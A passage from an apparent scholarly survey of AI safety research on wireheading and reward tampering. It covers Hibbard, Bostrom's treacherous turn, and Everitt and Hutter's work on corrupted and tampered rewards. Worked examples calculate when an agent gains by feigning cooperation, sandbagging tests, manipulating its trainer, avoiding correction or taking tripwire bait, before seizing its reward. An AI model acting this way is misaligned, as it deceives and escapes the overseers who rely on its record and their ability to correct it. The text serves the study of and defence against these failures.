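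Hibbard also considered agents that can modify themselves. He showed that an agent will keep its policy if it starts with the best one and changes it only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues later stated more generally, in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function.

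### What the trainer's number had provided

Hibbard acknowledges on a web page titled *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that his method requires an accurate model, but he replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. His example is a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

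The example also reveals a weakness in his own equations, which keep only the most probable program. Suppose the evidence makes it 90% likely that the object is a hair dryer and 10% likely that it is a pistol. Dry hair scores 1, wet hair 0.99 and death 0. An agent that considers both possibilities expects 0.9 from using the object and 0.99 from leaving it alone, so it doesn't use it. An agent that keeps only the hair-dryer program expects 1 from using the object, so it does. AIXI's weighted average over programs would avoid this mistake.

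Writing the utility function is a larger difficulty. In Hutter's painting example, a person could teach the agent to make blue paintings without describing blue or even noticing their own preference for it. Hibbard's designer has to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model, and the description has to match something inside that model, which is a program nobody has seen. Hibbard accepted that such descriptions are assumptions about the environment, so his approach won't work in every environment. He expected it to work for agents that people design to act in the physical world.

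Even there, the designer has to find the plants inside the program, just as the trainer has to be found in Dai's proposal. If the program tracks only patterns of coloured dots, the designer would need a rule for recognising a living plant in them, and a rule that accepted any green, upright shape might also accept a plastic plant. The robot could then satisfy the function by filling the greenhouse with plastic plants, without falsifying its percepts.

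The trainer also loses an easy way to correct the agent. If she notices the plastic plants and presses a button, AIXI treats the resulting 0 as a loss, but Hibbard's robot treats it as an observation. That observation changes the robot's goal only if the utility function gives her judgement a role.

### Letting simulated people judge

Hibbard later gave people's judgement a role. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) argued that no set of rules can adequately describe human values and that an AI should learn them statistically. The agent's model of the world includes people, so the agent can simulate them and calculate how they would value an outcome. The designer then doesn't have to define a good greenhouse, but the agent may again gain by changing the people whose opinions it consults.

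In his 2015 paper, Hibbard distinguished this problem, which he called corrupting the reward generator, from self-delusion, and cited Hutter's passage about manipulating and threatening teachers. The delusion box doesn't prevent or explain the problem, since an agent that has made people easier to please may perceive accurately that they are pleased.

Hibbard's remedy uses a utility function with three inputs: the history from which the agent learned its model, the moment at which people give their opinion, and the history they are judging. The designer has to choose the moment. If the agent always consults people as they currently are, it keeps up with their changing values but has an incentive to change those values itself. If it scores every past action by the values people hold at one common moment, it cannot learn that changing people brings higher scores. But the agent is defined so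 that this moment moves forward as time passes, while its calculations treat the moment as fixed. Hibbard warned that the agent might modify itself to stop the updates.

Hibbard chose to consult people as they were just before each action, and to give the action a value of 0 if it changed their values in its favour. To detect this, the agent has the events that followed the action scored twice, first by people as they were before the action and then by people as they were *n* cycles after it. A higher second score counts as evidence of manipulation. He offered three possible tests, which the table applies to changes in score measured one, two and three cycles after an action.

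| Action | Changes in score | No increase at any time | Average change not above 0 | Later changes count more, total not above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter the trainer, who later resents it | +0.3, −0.1, −0.25 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Win her over slowly after an argument | −0.3, −0.1, +0.25 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Give her a drug that makes everything delightful | +0.4, +0.4, +0.4 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

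Hibbard said that the agent's definition must include one of these tests, but not which one. The strictest test would rule out all three actions, but it would also penalise a robot for teaching its trainer to tell a healthy plant from a sick one, if she then valued its work more. None of the tests checks what caused the change, so if a friend talked the trainer into liking flowers just after the robot had planted some, the robot's action would receive a value of 0.

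Another problem is that penalising past manipulation may not prevent it in future. Hibbard's agent calculates these values for its past actions, learns to predict them, and then picks the action with the highest prediction. An agent that has seen flattery score 0 will probably avoid flattery, but it may not recognise a new method of persuasion as similar. Hibbard wrote that it was hard to imagine a proof that the agent would never corrupt human values. He suggested estimating the probability that it would, and expected safety to depend on statistical confidence instead of logical proof.

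## Bostrom on wireheading and the treacherous turn, 2012–2014

Bostrom published his objections in two parts, in 2012 and 2014, although writers often group them with those that Dewey, Ring and Orseau presented in 2011. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out a general theory of what very capable agents would do to reach their goals. It does not discuss wireheading, and it cites Dewey only in a footnote about the difficulty of giving an agent a goal that respects people. Bostrom made his arguments about reward in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he applied the theory to the problem of controlling such agents. Chapter 8 covers wireheading and the treacherous turn, chapter 9 reward as an incentive, and chapter 12 reward as a way to teach values.

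### Goals and the means to them

Bostrom defended two theses in the 2012 article. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He claimed only that such combinations are possible, not that they would be easy to build. AIXI illustrates the thesis because its predictions would be just as good if the sum in square brackets in its action rule were of something other than reward.

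The thesis matters for Hutter's proposal because an agent that keeps learning about its trainer will eventually understand what she wanted, but may not do it. In chapter 8, Bostrom argued that a superintelligent agent may well understand what its programmers meant, but that this knowledge would not change its final goal. The agent would use the knowledge to pursue that goal, for example by pretending to share their intentions until they could no longer shut it down.

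According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom credited Stephen Omohundro with the underlying idea. The table applies Bostrom's five examples of such goals to reward maximisers in general and to AIXI as Hutter defined it.

| Intermediate goal | Use to a reward maximiser | Does AIXI have this motive? |
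|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | It collects reward only while it runs | Yes, because it avoids futures with zero reward |
| Keeping its final goal | A version with another goal would stop collecting reward | No, because its candidate programs cannot represent a change to its action rule |
| Becoming more intelligent | Better plans bring more reward | Only as a motive to gather information, since no agent can expect more reward under the same prior |
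| Better technology | It makes the reward cheaper to obtain and protect | Yes |
| More resources | They help to secure the reward | Yes |

The article ends with an agent whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people as long as that brought it the most digits. But if it came to expect that destroying people would bring it more, Bostrom wrote, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Hutter's trainer is in a similar position, because her button makes cooperation valuable to the agent only as the best means to its goal.

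### Why a full reward would not satisfy the agent

In chapter 8, Bostrom treats wireheading as a case of "perverse instantiation", in which an agent fulfils its stated goal in a way that violates its designers' intentions. Here the goal is to maximise future reward, and the designers hope to get good behaviour by rewarding it. This works until the agent gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody can stop it. The agent can then get the most reward by taking over the reward mechanism and holding the signal at its maximum.

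Bostrom argued that such an agent would still take an interest in the world, since even a heroin addict acts to secure the next dose. The agent maximises the reward it expects over its whole future, and a full reward today does not guarantee one tomorrow. Holding the signal at its maximum may take very little of the agent's time and intelligence, leaving the rest for prolonging and protecting the reward.

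Each extra layer of defence helps the agent less than the one before, but still helps. The earlier agent, for example, has seized its reward with 950 cycles left and faces a 0.1% chance in each cycle of losing it for good. Each layer cuts this chance by 90%.

| Layers of defence | Chance of losing the reward, per cycle | Expected total reward | Gain from the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 613 | – |
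| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 906 | 293 |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 945.5 | 39 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 949.5 | 4 |

The horizon and the highest possible reward are fixed in this example, so the agent can make its reward more secure but can't increase it or make it last longer. If it had to give up ten cycles of reward to build each layer, it would stop after the second. But an agent that can build defences while still collecting its reward has no reason to stop. Bostrom added that when the agent runs out of ideas for defences, it can still build more computers to search for risks it has overlooked.

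Ring and Orseau had already argued that an agent with a delusion box would try to survive. Bostrom argued further that its demand for resources would have no natural limit. He used the term "infrastructure profusion" for an agent turning much of the reachable universe into equipment for its goal and ruining humanity's future as a side effect. In 2012, he had explained that expansion might take few initial resources, since a single self-replicating space probe would be enough to start colonising much of the observable universe. He also noted that people are physical resources as well as possible threats. Her button would no longer threaten an agent that had locked its trainer out, but the agent could still use the land, energy and materials that people need.

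Giving the agent a more modest goal may not help. Bostrom considered an agent that has to make a million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has made them, so it always has a reason to check again. An agent receiving its full reward can see its current reward, but it cannot be certain of the next one. Telling the agent to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success may not help either, because the plan with the highest possible chance also meets that standard and may be the first one the agent thinks of.

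The argument does not cover every reward maximiser. Bostrom acknowledged in 2012 that an agent may lose more than it gains by expanding if it lacks the technology to do so efficiently or faces competitors of similar strength.

### The treacherous turn

In chapter 8, Bostrom objected to testing an agent in a closed environment and releasing it if it behaves well. He argued that an agent with harmful goals would also behave well there if it was intelligent enough to see that this would get it released. It might also hide its abilities by under-reporting its progress or deliberately failing the harder tests. Such an agent cooperates while it is weak, increasingly well as it becomes more intelligent, but turns on people without warning once it is strong enough to prevail. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. Yudkowsky's 2003 story about a selfish AI followed the same course.

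Experience with weaker systems could hide the danger. Bostrom imagined years in which driverless vehicles and military robots cause accidents through poor judgement, and each gain in intelligence makes them safer. People would conclude, from good data on every system they had tested, that more intelligent systems are safer. That conclusion would fail for the first system able to plan around its overseers.

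A treacherous turn can happen without an earlier plan to deceive. Bostrom gave the example of an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money, and the sponsor becomes happier as the AI improves. Then it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would produce happiness more reliably. Until that moment, an inspector who could read all its plans would have found nothing wrong. An agent rewarded by a human trainer might likewise serve her honestly until it discovers a way to seize the reward.

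*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, lists two abilities that can bring on the change: taking what the agent wants by force, and resisting attempts to shut it down or alter its goals. In Bostrom's account, though, an agent might let people shut it down. If it expected its programmers to give its successor a similar goal, it might fail in some reassuring way so that they would trust the successor more. AIXI would have no reason to do this, because it counts only the rewards it receives itself.

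### When waiting pays

An agent's choice to serve, wait or strike depends on its chances of success. In the earlier example, with 1,000 cycles left, serving earns 0.7 per cycle, and a successful seizure earns 1 per cycle after 50 cycles without reward. If a failed attempt ends all reward, the agent will prefer trying now to serving to the end only if its chance of success is above 700/950, or about 74%.

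Now suppose the chance of success is only 50%, but the agent expects it to rise to 90% after 100 cycles, perhaps because the trainer will have given the agent control of more equipment by then.

| Course of action | Calculation | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Try now | 0.5 × 950 | 475 |
| Serve to the end | 0.7 × 1,000 | 700 |
| Serve for 100 cycles, then try | 0.7 × 100 + 0.9 × 850 | 835 |

The agent does best if it serves for 100 cycles and then makes its attempt. The odds of success have changed by the time it turns, but its goal and action rule are the same as before.

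It can also afford to be patient. If the better odds arrive after *w* cycles, waiting for them is worth

$$0.7w+0.9(950-w)=855-0.2w,$$

which is more than 700 as long as *w* is below 775. The agent might therefore serve faultlessly for more than three quarters of its remaining life while intending to seize the reward at the end of it.

### What a good record reveals

During the first 100 cycles, the trainer sees only good service, as she would from a loyal agent. The record helps her only if waiting agents sometimes give themselves away. Suppose she begins by thinking that her agent is equally likely to be loyal or waiting, and that a loyal agent never does anything suspicious. Let *d* be the probability that a waiting agent would have done something she noticed. After a clean record, the probability that her agent is waiting is

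$$P(\text{waiting}\mid\text{clean record})=\frac{1-d}{2-d}.$$

| Chance that a waiting agent gives itself away | Probability that the agent is waiting, after a clean record |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |

One objection to the treacherous turn is that weak agents would make clumsy attempts, which would put the trainer near the bottom of this table. An agent that does not yet know how the trainer reacts might press the reward button to find out, just as AIXI tried the less promising action in the two-program example. An agent that overrates its chances might also act too soon. If it believes it has an 80% chance of succeeding and expects no better one, it will try at once, even if its real chance is 50%.

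Chapter 9 describes ways to catch such attempts. A tripwire checks a system for signs of dangerous activity and shuts it down if it finds any. Developers can also set out bait, such as a fake internet connection that triggers a shutdown when the system tries to use it. Bostrom considered tripwires important during development but doubted that they could restrain a full superintelligence. In the example, an agent with no better prospects takes any bait that seems more than 74% likely to work. An agent that expects 90% odds in 100 cycles already has a plan worth 835, so it takes the bait only if it seems more than 88% likely to work.

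How people respond to an early attempt matters as much as whether they detect it. Bostrom warned that a project gains no safety if its managers restart the system after a token change that keeps the tripwire from going off again. A trainer who penalises every attempt she notices may also end up with an agent that makes only the attempts she would miss. That would lower *d* and make the agent's clean record worth less as evidence.

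Others object that the treacherous turn requires abilities an agent may not have. To wait for better odds, the agent has to know that someone is judging it, predict her reactions and compare plans that run for hundreds of cycles. Bostrom attributed the failure of behavioural testing to general intelligence's ability to plan strategically. AIXI by definition plans as far as its horizon and can learn about its trainer as it learns about anything else, but separate evidence is needed that other agents have these abilities. The sponsor example answers part of the objection, since the AI in it had no earlier plan to deceive anyone. It would still need foresight to hide its discovery until nobody could stop it. Otherwise, it might try to use the electrodes while the sponsor could still switch it off.

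A short horizon also weakens the incentive to seize the reward. The agent needs a 74% chance of success with 1,000 cycles left, 78% with 500 and 93% with 200. Below the earlier threshold of about 167 cycles, even certain success doesn't justify an attempt. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to part of chapter 8, makes a similar point about infrastructure, which is less worth building for an agent with a short horizon or a goal that takes few resources to fulfil. But this protection depends on how long a seizure takes. If the agent finds a method that takes 5 cycles instead of 50, a seizure certain to succeed is worthwhile with as few as 17 cycles left.

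Discounting later rewards without setting a last cycle may not stop an agent from acquiring resources either. Bostrom asked whether an agent that discounts the future at a constant rate would eventually stop sending out space probes. The resources a probe brings back in 100 million years are worth almost nothing to the agent today, but so are the resources used to launch it at that time. The discount shrinks both values by about the same factor, so the launch remains worthwhile.

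### Reward as payment

In chapter 9, Bostrom treated reward as an incentive to cooperate. The agent already has some final goal, and the people in charge try to make cooperation the best way to achieve it. If they do not know what that goal is, Bostrom argued, they cannot tell how large the reward has to be, and the agent might take extreme risks for a small chance of controlling much of the universe. Offering it more than it could hope to gain by rebelling might take a great deal of resources.

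Bostrom therefore considered giving the agent a goal that humans could easily satisfy. For example, its final goal might be that nobody ever presses a particular red button. The button could be made of modelling clay and connected to nothing, as long as the agent believes the button is more likely to stay unpressed if the agent cooperates.

The agent could also value "cryptographic reward tokens", secret sequences of numbers that its designers generate before building it. Its motivation system could recognise a genuine token, but the agent could not compute one, so it could not produce tokens with Ring and Orseau's delusion box. People would store the tokens securely, hand them out one at a time while the agent cooperated, and destroy the rest if it tried to take them.

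Bostrom proposed making the first token worth 99% of the utility that the agent can ever obtain, the second worth 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose a cooperating agent receives each token with a probability of 99%, a rebellion carries a 2% risk of losing the next token, and later tokens cannot make up for a lost one. On a scale where all the tokens together are worth 1, the two options compare as follows:

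$$\text{cooperate: }0.99\times 1=0.99\qquad\text{rebel: at most }0.98\times0.99+0.01=0.9802$$

The agent cooperates even if rebelling would guarantee it every later token. Given the same guarantee, AIXI would rebel if rewards were equal over 1,000 cycles, because the next reward would be only a thousandth of the total.

But the margin is narrow. If people were slightly less reliable, so that a cooperating agent had a 98% chance of receiving each token, cooperation would be worth 0.98, and the agent might do better by rebelling. Bostrom wrote that an agent might not trust people to deliver the tokens, because they might change their minds, raise the standard, overlook good work or become incapacitated. Hutter had advised trainers to raise the standard as the agent improved. The scheme also assumes that people can tell whether the agent's work is in their interest, which Dai had questioned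 in 2002.

Bostrom discussed why rewarding an agent for its service might work better if the agent suspects that it is living in a computer simulation whose creators will reward it for cooperating. Suppose seizing the reward would certainly succeed in the real world but bring nothing in a simulation, while serving earns 0.7 per cycle in either. The agent keeps serving if it gives the simulation a probability above 26%. Bostrom expected this to restrain mainly agents with modest goals, such as collecting a fixed supply of tokens. An agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible would act as if its world were real, because it could make far more of them in the real world than in a simulation.

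### Reward as a teacher

Hutter also wanted the reward to teach the agent what is good. Bostrom discussed this use of reward in chapter 12 under the heading of value loading, the problem of giving an agent the final goals that people want it to have. A reinforcement learner learns something that looks like values, as when a backgammon program gradually learns to judge how good each position is. But Bostrom pointed out that these judgements are only estimates of how much reward a position will lead to, and the final goal is still to maximise future reward. Hutter's painter likewise learns that blue paintings earn reward but does not come to value them.

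Bostrom concluded that wireheading remains likely in any reinforcement learner whose model of the world is good enough for it to think of doing so. People can physically keep a weak agent away from its reward channel. But any such agent has the incentive Dewey described to break the link between its reward and people's wishes, so Bostrom called the relationship "fundamentally antagonistic". He still accepted that a safe system might use reinforcement learning, provided its motivation was not organised around maximising reward.

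Bostrom extended the argument to actor–critic systems, in which one module chooses actions and another scores them. An actor that tries to minimise the critic's disapproval could modify or remove the critic, much as a dictator dissolves a parliament. Welch had made a similar objection to Dewey's agents. Dewey's answer limits Bostrom's argument too, because if the present critic scores the plan to tamper, the actor gains nothing by tampering.

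### Value learning over possible worlds

Bostrom then considered Dewey's alternative, the value learner, and gave his own version, which chooses the action

$$y=\arg\max_{y}\sum_{w}P(w\mid E,y)\sum_{U}U(w)\,P(\mathcal V(U)\mid w).$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $y$ is an action and $E$ is all the evidence the agent has when it chooses.
- $w$ is a possible world, and $P(w\mid E,y)$ is the probability that it is the real one if the agent takes action $y$.
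- $U(w)$ is the score that a candidate utility function gives to that world.
- $\mathcal V(U)$ is the statement that $U$ meets the value criterion, the designers' test for the right utility function.

Bostrom's utility functions score worlds, much as Hibbard's score the states of a model, whereas Dewey's score histories. The probability of each utility function also depends on the world, as it does in Armstrong's 2015 version.

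Bostrom illustrated the idea with an agent that has to realise the values described in a sealed letter. Suppose the letter tells a robot either to maximise the harvest or to protect an old orchard, and the robot could maximise the harvest by felling the orchard. Following the letter's instruction scores 1, but reading the letter first lowers the score by 5%. If *q* is the probability that the letter tells the robot to protect the orchard, felling the trees at once has an expected score of 1 − *q* and reading first scores 0.95, so the robot reads first only if *q* is above 5%. In Bostrom's own example, the agent similarly will not turn the planet into computers before reading the letter, provided that it thinks the letter is sufficiently likely to concern human welfare.

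The formula leaves the value criterion undefined, and Bostrom presented it partly as a way to isolate that problem. If the criterion refers to whatever the letter says, the agent can replace the letter with one whose request is already satisfied, such as that every integer have a larger one. The criterion has to specify the letter's contents at a particular time. If the designers define time by a clock, the agent may change the clock. In practice, the values would probably not be written in a letter, and the agent would have to infer them from something like human brains.

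Bostrom described two "half-baked" ideas for defining the criterion. In one, from the researcher Paul Christiano, designers would define the right utility function as whatever a particular human brain would output after working in a virtual room with an unlimited computer. Nobody would have to run this calculation, because the agent could treat its result as an unknown mathematical fact and look for evidence about it. Threatening the trainer or rewriting a letter would not change the result. The designers would still need a mathematical definition of the brain, but Christiano observed that this definition could be far too complicated for anyone to compute.

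## Attempts to keep human reward and remove the incentive to seize it, 2012–2025

Dewey, Hibbard and Bostrom all looked for agents with a goal other than reward. Reward had been attractive because a person can give it without writing down what she wants, and Hutter and his co-authors spent much of the next decade trying to keep that advantage. Most of their designs still have a person judging the agent, but change what the agent does with her judgement.

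### Hutter's position in 2012

In his 2012 review of his theory's first decade, Hutter still expected teachers to supply part of the reward. He listed questions about an AIXI robot let loose in society and briefly answered some. He wrote that the robot would "likely" not take drugs, because death would leave it little long-term reward, but he referred readers to Ring and Orseau, who had argued the opposite a year earlier. He listed manipulating or threatening the teacher without saying how likely it was, and he left open whether a pure reward maximiser would be friendly or a psychopath.

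Hutter thought many of the answers depended on the robot's upbringing. A robot raised to believe that it would go to heaven, with maximal reward forever, would probably kill itself, while one raised to expect hell would not. The teacher changes what the robot expects but not its goal. A teacher might likewise deter the robot from seizing the reward by convincing it that punishment would follow. The belief might last, since the robot would not want to test it, but other things the robot learned about its teacher and its own wiring could undermine it.

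### Reward as evidence

By 2016, Hutter had accepted much more of the criticism. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Tom Everitt and Hutter, who worked together at the Australian National University, accepted that a sufficiently intelligent chess agent would set its sensors to report the maximum reward instead of trying to win. They agreed with Hibbard that a utility function over states of the world avoids this, but they considered such a function hard to write, especially if the agent is a neural network whose internal states nobody can read.

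Their compromise was value reinforcement learning. The trainer still gives rewards, but the agent treats each one as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to maximize that function.

The model covers a single action and a single reward. The action leads to a state of the world, which includes the chessboard and the condition of the agent's sensors. The trainer looks at the state and issues the reward that the true utility function assigns to it. The agent receives this reward unchanged if its sensors are intact, and otherwise receives whatever the sensors turn it into.

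Learning from the reward does not remove the incentive by itself. Everitt and Hutter first considered an agent that values an action at

$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\sum_u C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s).$$

Here $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that reward $r$ arrives in that state, and $C(u\mid s,r)$ is the probability that the agent would then give to utility function $u$. Once the agent has received $r$ in state $s$, it keeps only the functions that give $s$ a score of $r$. The last sum therefore always equals $r$, so the formula reduces to the expected reward and the agent still maximises reward.

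In their example, the agent considers two utility functions. The first has a probability of 2/3 and scores losing at −1. The second has a probability of 1/3 and scores losing at 1. Both score a neutral position at 0. The agent can choose its evidence, as the child does by asking the mother about a career. If it loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, the second function appears to be right and losing appears to have been a success.

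### The consistency constraint

Everitt and Hutter removed this option by comparing two of the agent's own beliefs. $B(r\mid s)$ is its forecast of the number that will arrive, and it takes tampering into account. $C(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the true utility function gives the state a score of $r$. The agent may take an action only if

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action might lead to. They call such actions consistency-preserving.

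| Action | Chance that a 1 arrives | Chance that the state is worth 1 | Allowed? | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the position neutral | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Lose, with the sensor intact | 1/3 | 1/3 | Yes | −1/3 |
| Lose, with the sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | 1/3 | No | (1) |

The agent keeps the position neutral. The constraint excludes the third action because the agent is certain that action would bring a reward it has no reason to think it deserves. The designer did not have to list the actions that count as tampering or find the sensor in the agent's model of the world.

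Their main theorem is that for every permitted action, the value reduces to

$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_u C(u)\,u(s),$$

in which the received reward no longer appears. The proof takes one step. When the two beliefs agree, the average of what the agent expects to believe about $u$ after the reward equals what it believes now, which is close to Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics. The agent can still learn from the reward that actually arrives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change anyone's opinion about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Tampering is like holding up a picture of milk while opening the door.

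They also explain why a designer should not simply build the second formula into an agent and update $C(u)$ after each reward. The agent's goal would then change slightly in every cycle, so it would have a reason to stop its future self from learning. The constrained agent has no such reason, because it values actions by what it will believe later.

The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The two beliefs agree whenever the sensors are intact.
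- At least one action satisfies the constraint.
- The sensors stay intact unless the agent deliberately interferes with them. Everitt and Hutter need this to show that the agent learns the true function, since the formula alone shows only that it gains nothing from tampering.

The designer is responsible for the first. Everitt and Hutter suggest finding a few states in which the sensors are certainly intact, such as supervised runs in a laboratory, and using the agent's reward forecasts in those states to calculate the probabilities of the utility functions. Each state gives one equation per possible reward, so with ten utility functions and seven possible rewards, the designer needs at least two states.

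Their experiment used 20 states, which combined five situations with four conditions of the sensor: intact, reversed in sign, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, and the agent could move to any state. The reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent recovered the probabilities of the ten utility functions from two intact states, and under most settings its constraint permitted only states with an intact sensor. The result confirms the algebra but hardly tests the design, because the designers supplied the short list of utility functions and the agent made only one choice.

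For Hutter's proposal, the main weakness of this model is that the trainer cannot be wrong. The model defines the number she issues as the true utility of the state, so when Dai's trainer accepts a flawed proof, the proof counts as good. The constraint protects the link between her judgement and the agent, and it might also rule out threats that make her press the button against her judgement. It does not protect against an agent that tailors what it writes to the gaps in her judgement.

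The mathematics has other difficulties. If the list includes a utility function that values a high sensor reading for its own sake, the received reward always fits that function, even after tampering. Everitt and Hutter hoped that such functions would have too little prior weight to matter. The constraint must also hold in every state that an action might lead to, however improbable. An agent like AIXI, which gives some weight to every computable possibility, would probably consider a broken sensor possible after any action, so the constraint might rule out every action. Everitt and Hutter asked whether it would be enough for the constraint to hold on average, and left the extension to more than one cycle for later work.

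### When the reward may be wrong

A year later, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna, Hutter and colleagues dropped the assumption that the trainer is always right. Their co-authors included Orseau, who had helped to invent the delusion box, and Legg, who had taken part in the 2003 mailing-list debate. The paper treats wireheading, software bugs, faulty sensors and deceived supervisors as one problem, in which the reward the agent observes differs from the reward it ought to receive. In one example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game got a high score by circling a small lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, but lost every race. In another, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

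Every state in their model has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. A corruption function, which can differ from state to state, turns the true reward into the observed one. They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the environment from the start.

Their impossibility result applies when the agent cannot rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. Every agent's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each environment with another in which a state worth $x$ in the first is worth $1-x$, and the corruption function compensates so that the agent observes the same rewards in both.

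For example, the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.7 when it bakes cakes. The shower may really be worth 1 and the cakes 0, or the other way round. If the robot spends *n* of 100 cycles in the shower and the rest baking, it earns a true reward of *n* in the first case and 100 − *n* in the second. A fully informed robot would earn 100 in either case, so the regret is 100 − *n* in the first and *n* in the second. The larger of the two is at least 50, and even the most intelligent robot can't improve on that worst case by more than one that chooses by tossing a coin.

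Everitt and colleagues did not find this surprising, because a reward that can be false in any way carries no information. But the result shows that greater intelligence cannot repair an unreliable reward unless someone supplies an assumption about where it is reliable. They therefore assumed that designers can guarantee the reward in some states, such as when the robot is back in the laboratory, and that at most *q* of the other states are corrupt. They also made the environment easy, with no traps and plenty of states that deserve a high reward. Even then, agents that knew the reward might be corrupt and tried to allow for it could suffer nearly the maximum regret.

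### Feedback from somewhere else

One problem is that in ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot can learn the reward for standing in the shower only by standing there. If the shower corrupts its reward sensor, each later visit repeats the false reading. If the trainer instead tells the robot in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower, the fault in the shower does not affect that feedback. Everitt and colleagues call learning from such feedback decoupled reinforcement learning.

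Once the robot can receive reports on the same state from different places, it can compare them. If at most two places corrupt their reports, at least three out of five reports from different places are uncorrupted. In general, if at most *q* places corrupt their reports, 2*q* + 1 reports from different places are enough for an uncorrupted majority.

On this basis, Everitt and colleagues compared several ways an agent could learn values. They judged it safest for the agent to learn from stories, which describe situations it is not in, or from a trainer who evaluates only part of its experience. They were less confident about an agent that infers values by watching a supervisor act. Such an agent might misread what she does in one state as a wish to stay there, and then have no other source to correct the mistake.

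This remedy works best when the fault is confined to one place, such as a short circuit in the shower. A manipulated trainer, however, has the same false beliefs in every room. If the robot has persuaded her that showers are good for robots, all five reports will agree and be wrong. Everitt and colleagues claimed only that richer feedback can sometimes deal completely with systematic sensory errors.

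Their second remedy, called quantilisation, has the agent choose at random among all states whose observed reward is high enough, instead of choosing the state with the highest. Suppose 200 states show a reward of at least 0.8, and ten of these are corrupt states that show 1 but are worth nothing. If no uncorrupted state shows 1, an agent that maximises observed reward chooses a corrupt state and earns 0. An agent that chooses at random among the 200 has a 5% chance of doing so and can expect a true reward of at least 0.76. If 150 of the 200 were corrupt, that guarantee would fall to 0.2. The method also gives up some reward when no states are corrupt, because the agent doesn't always choose the best state it knows.

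### Tampering with the reward function

Engineers today often train a program on people's judgements and let that program issue the reward. An agent could then interfere with the program, with the feedback that trains it, or with the information the program receives about the world. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues class the first two as tampering with the reward function, since both change the function, and treat the third separately.

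Researchers have looked for the agent's motives with causal influence diagrams, which draw an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards its objective. For an ordinary reward maximiser, one such chain runs from today's action through tomorrow's reward function to tomorrow's reward. The researchers' remedies remove this chain. The method can prove that a motive is absent, but a chain shows only that the motive is possible.

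Their running example is a small grid in which the agent should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. Its reward function starts out rewarding rocks by mistake. The trainer corrects the function if the agent visits her square. The agent can also avoid her, or step on two other squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and 1.

| Agent | How it scores the future | What it does on the grid | Main weakness |
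|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | By whatever reward function is in place at the time | Sets both rewards to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds | Tampers |
| Current-function agent that expects changes | By today's function, knowing that later actions will follow later functions | Avoids the trainer and collects rocks | Resists correction |
| Current-function agent that ignores changes | By today's function, as if it would control all later actions | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds | Does not protect its function from accidents |
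| Direct learner | By the intended function, with the trainer's corrections as evidence | Visits the trainer as soon as possible | Needs a correct account of what her corrections reveal |
| Counterfactual agent | By the function she would have set if it had followed a fixed safe policy | Predicts her correction and collects diamonds | May ignore a real correction |

The two current-function agents apply Dewey's reply to Welch, so neither gains anything by giving itself a more generous function. But the first has an incentive to make its later actions serve today's function, so it keeps the trainer away to stop her changing it. The second plans as if it would stay in control of its later actions, so it has no incentive to influence whether she changes the function. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between them depends on whether a designer cares more about accidents or about being able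 to make corrections.

The last two agents apply Armstrong's idea of a learning process that the agent cannot influence. Unlike the agent that ignores changes, they can prepare for a correction they expect. They still have a motive to learn more about what the trainer wants, which will often be useful but might lead an agent to interrogate her by force. The direct learner also depends on its designer's account of how the trainer's behaviour reflects her wishes. If this account assumes that she always acts more or less rationally, the agent may misread corrections that it has distorted.

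All these conclusions require the reward function, or the trainer's feedback for the direct learner, to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if people read the reward function and respond to what they find. The agent could then alter the function to look cooperative. A trainer checking for tampering would read the function and act on the result, so the check could bring back the agent's motive to change it.

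### Tampering with what the reward function sees

An agent that does not alter its reward function may still feed it false observations, as Ring and Orseau's agents did with the delusion box. In a second version of the grid, the agent can stick fake diamonds to its camera, and the reward function counts them as real.

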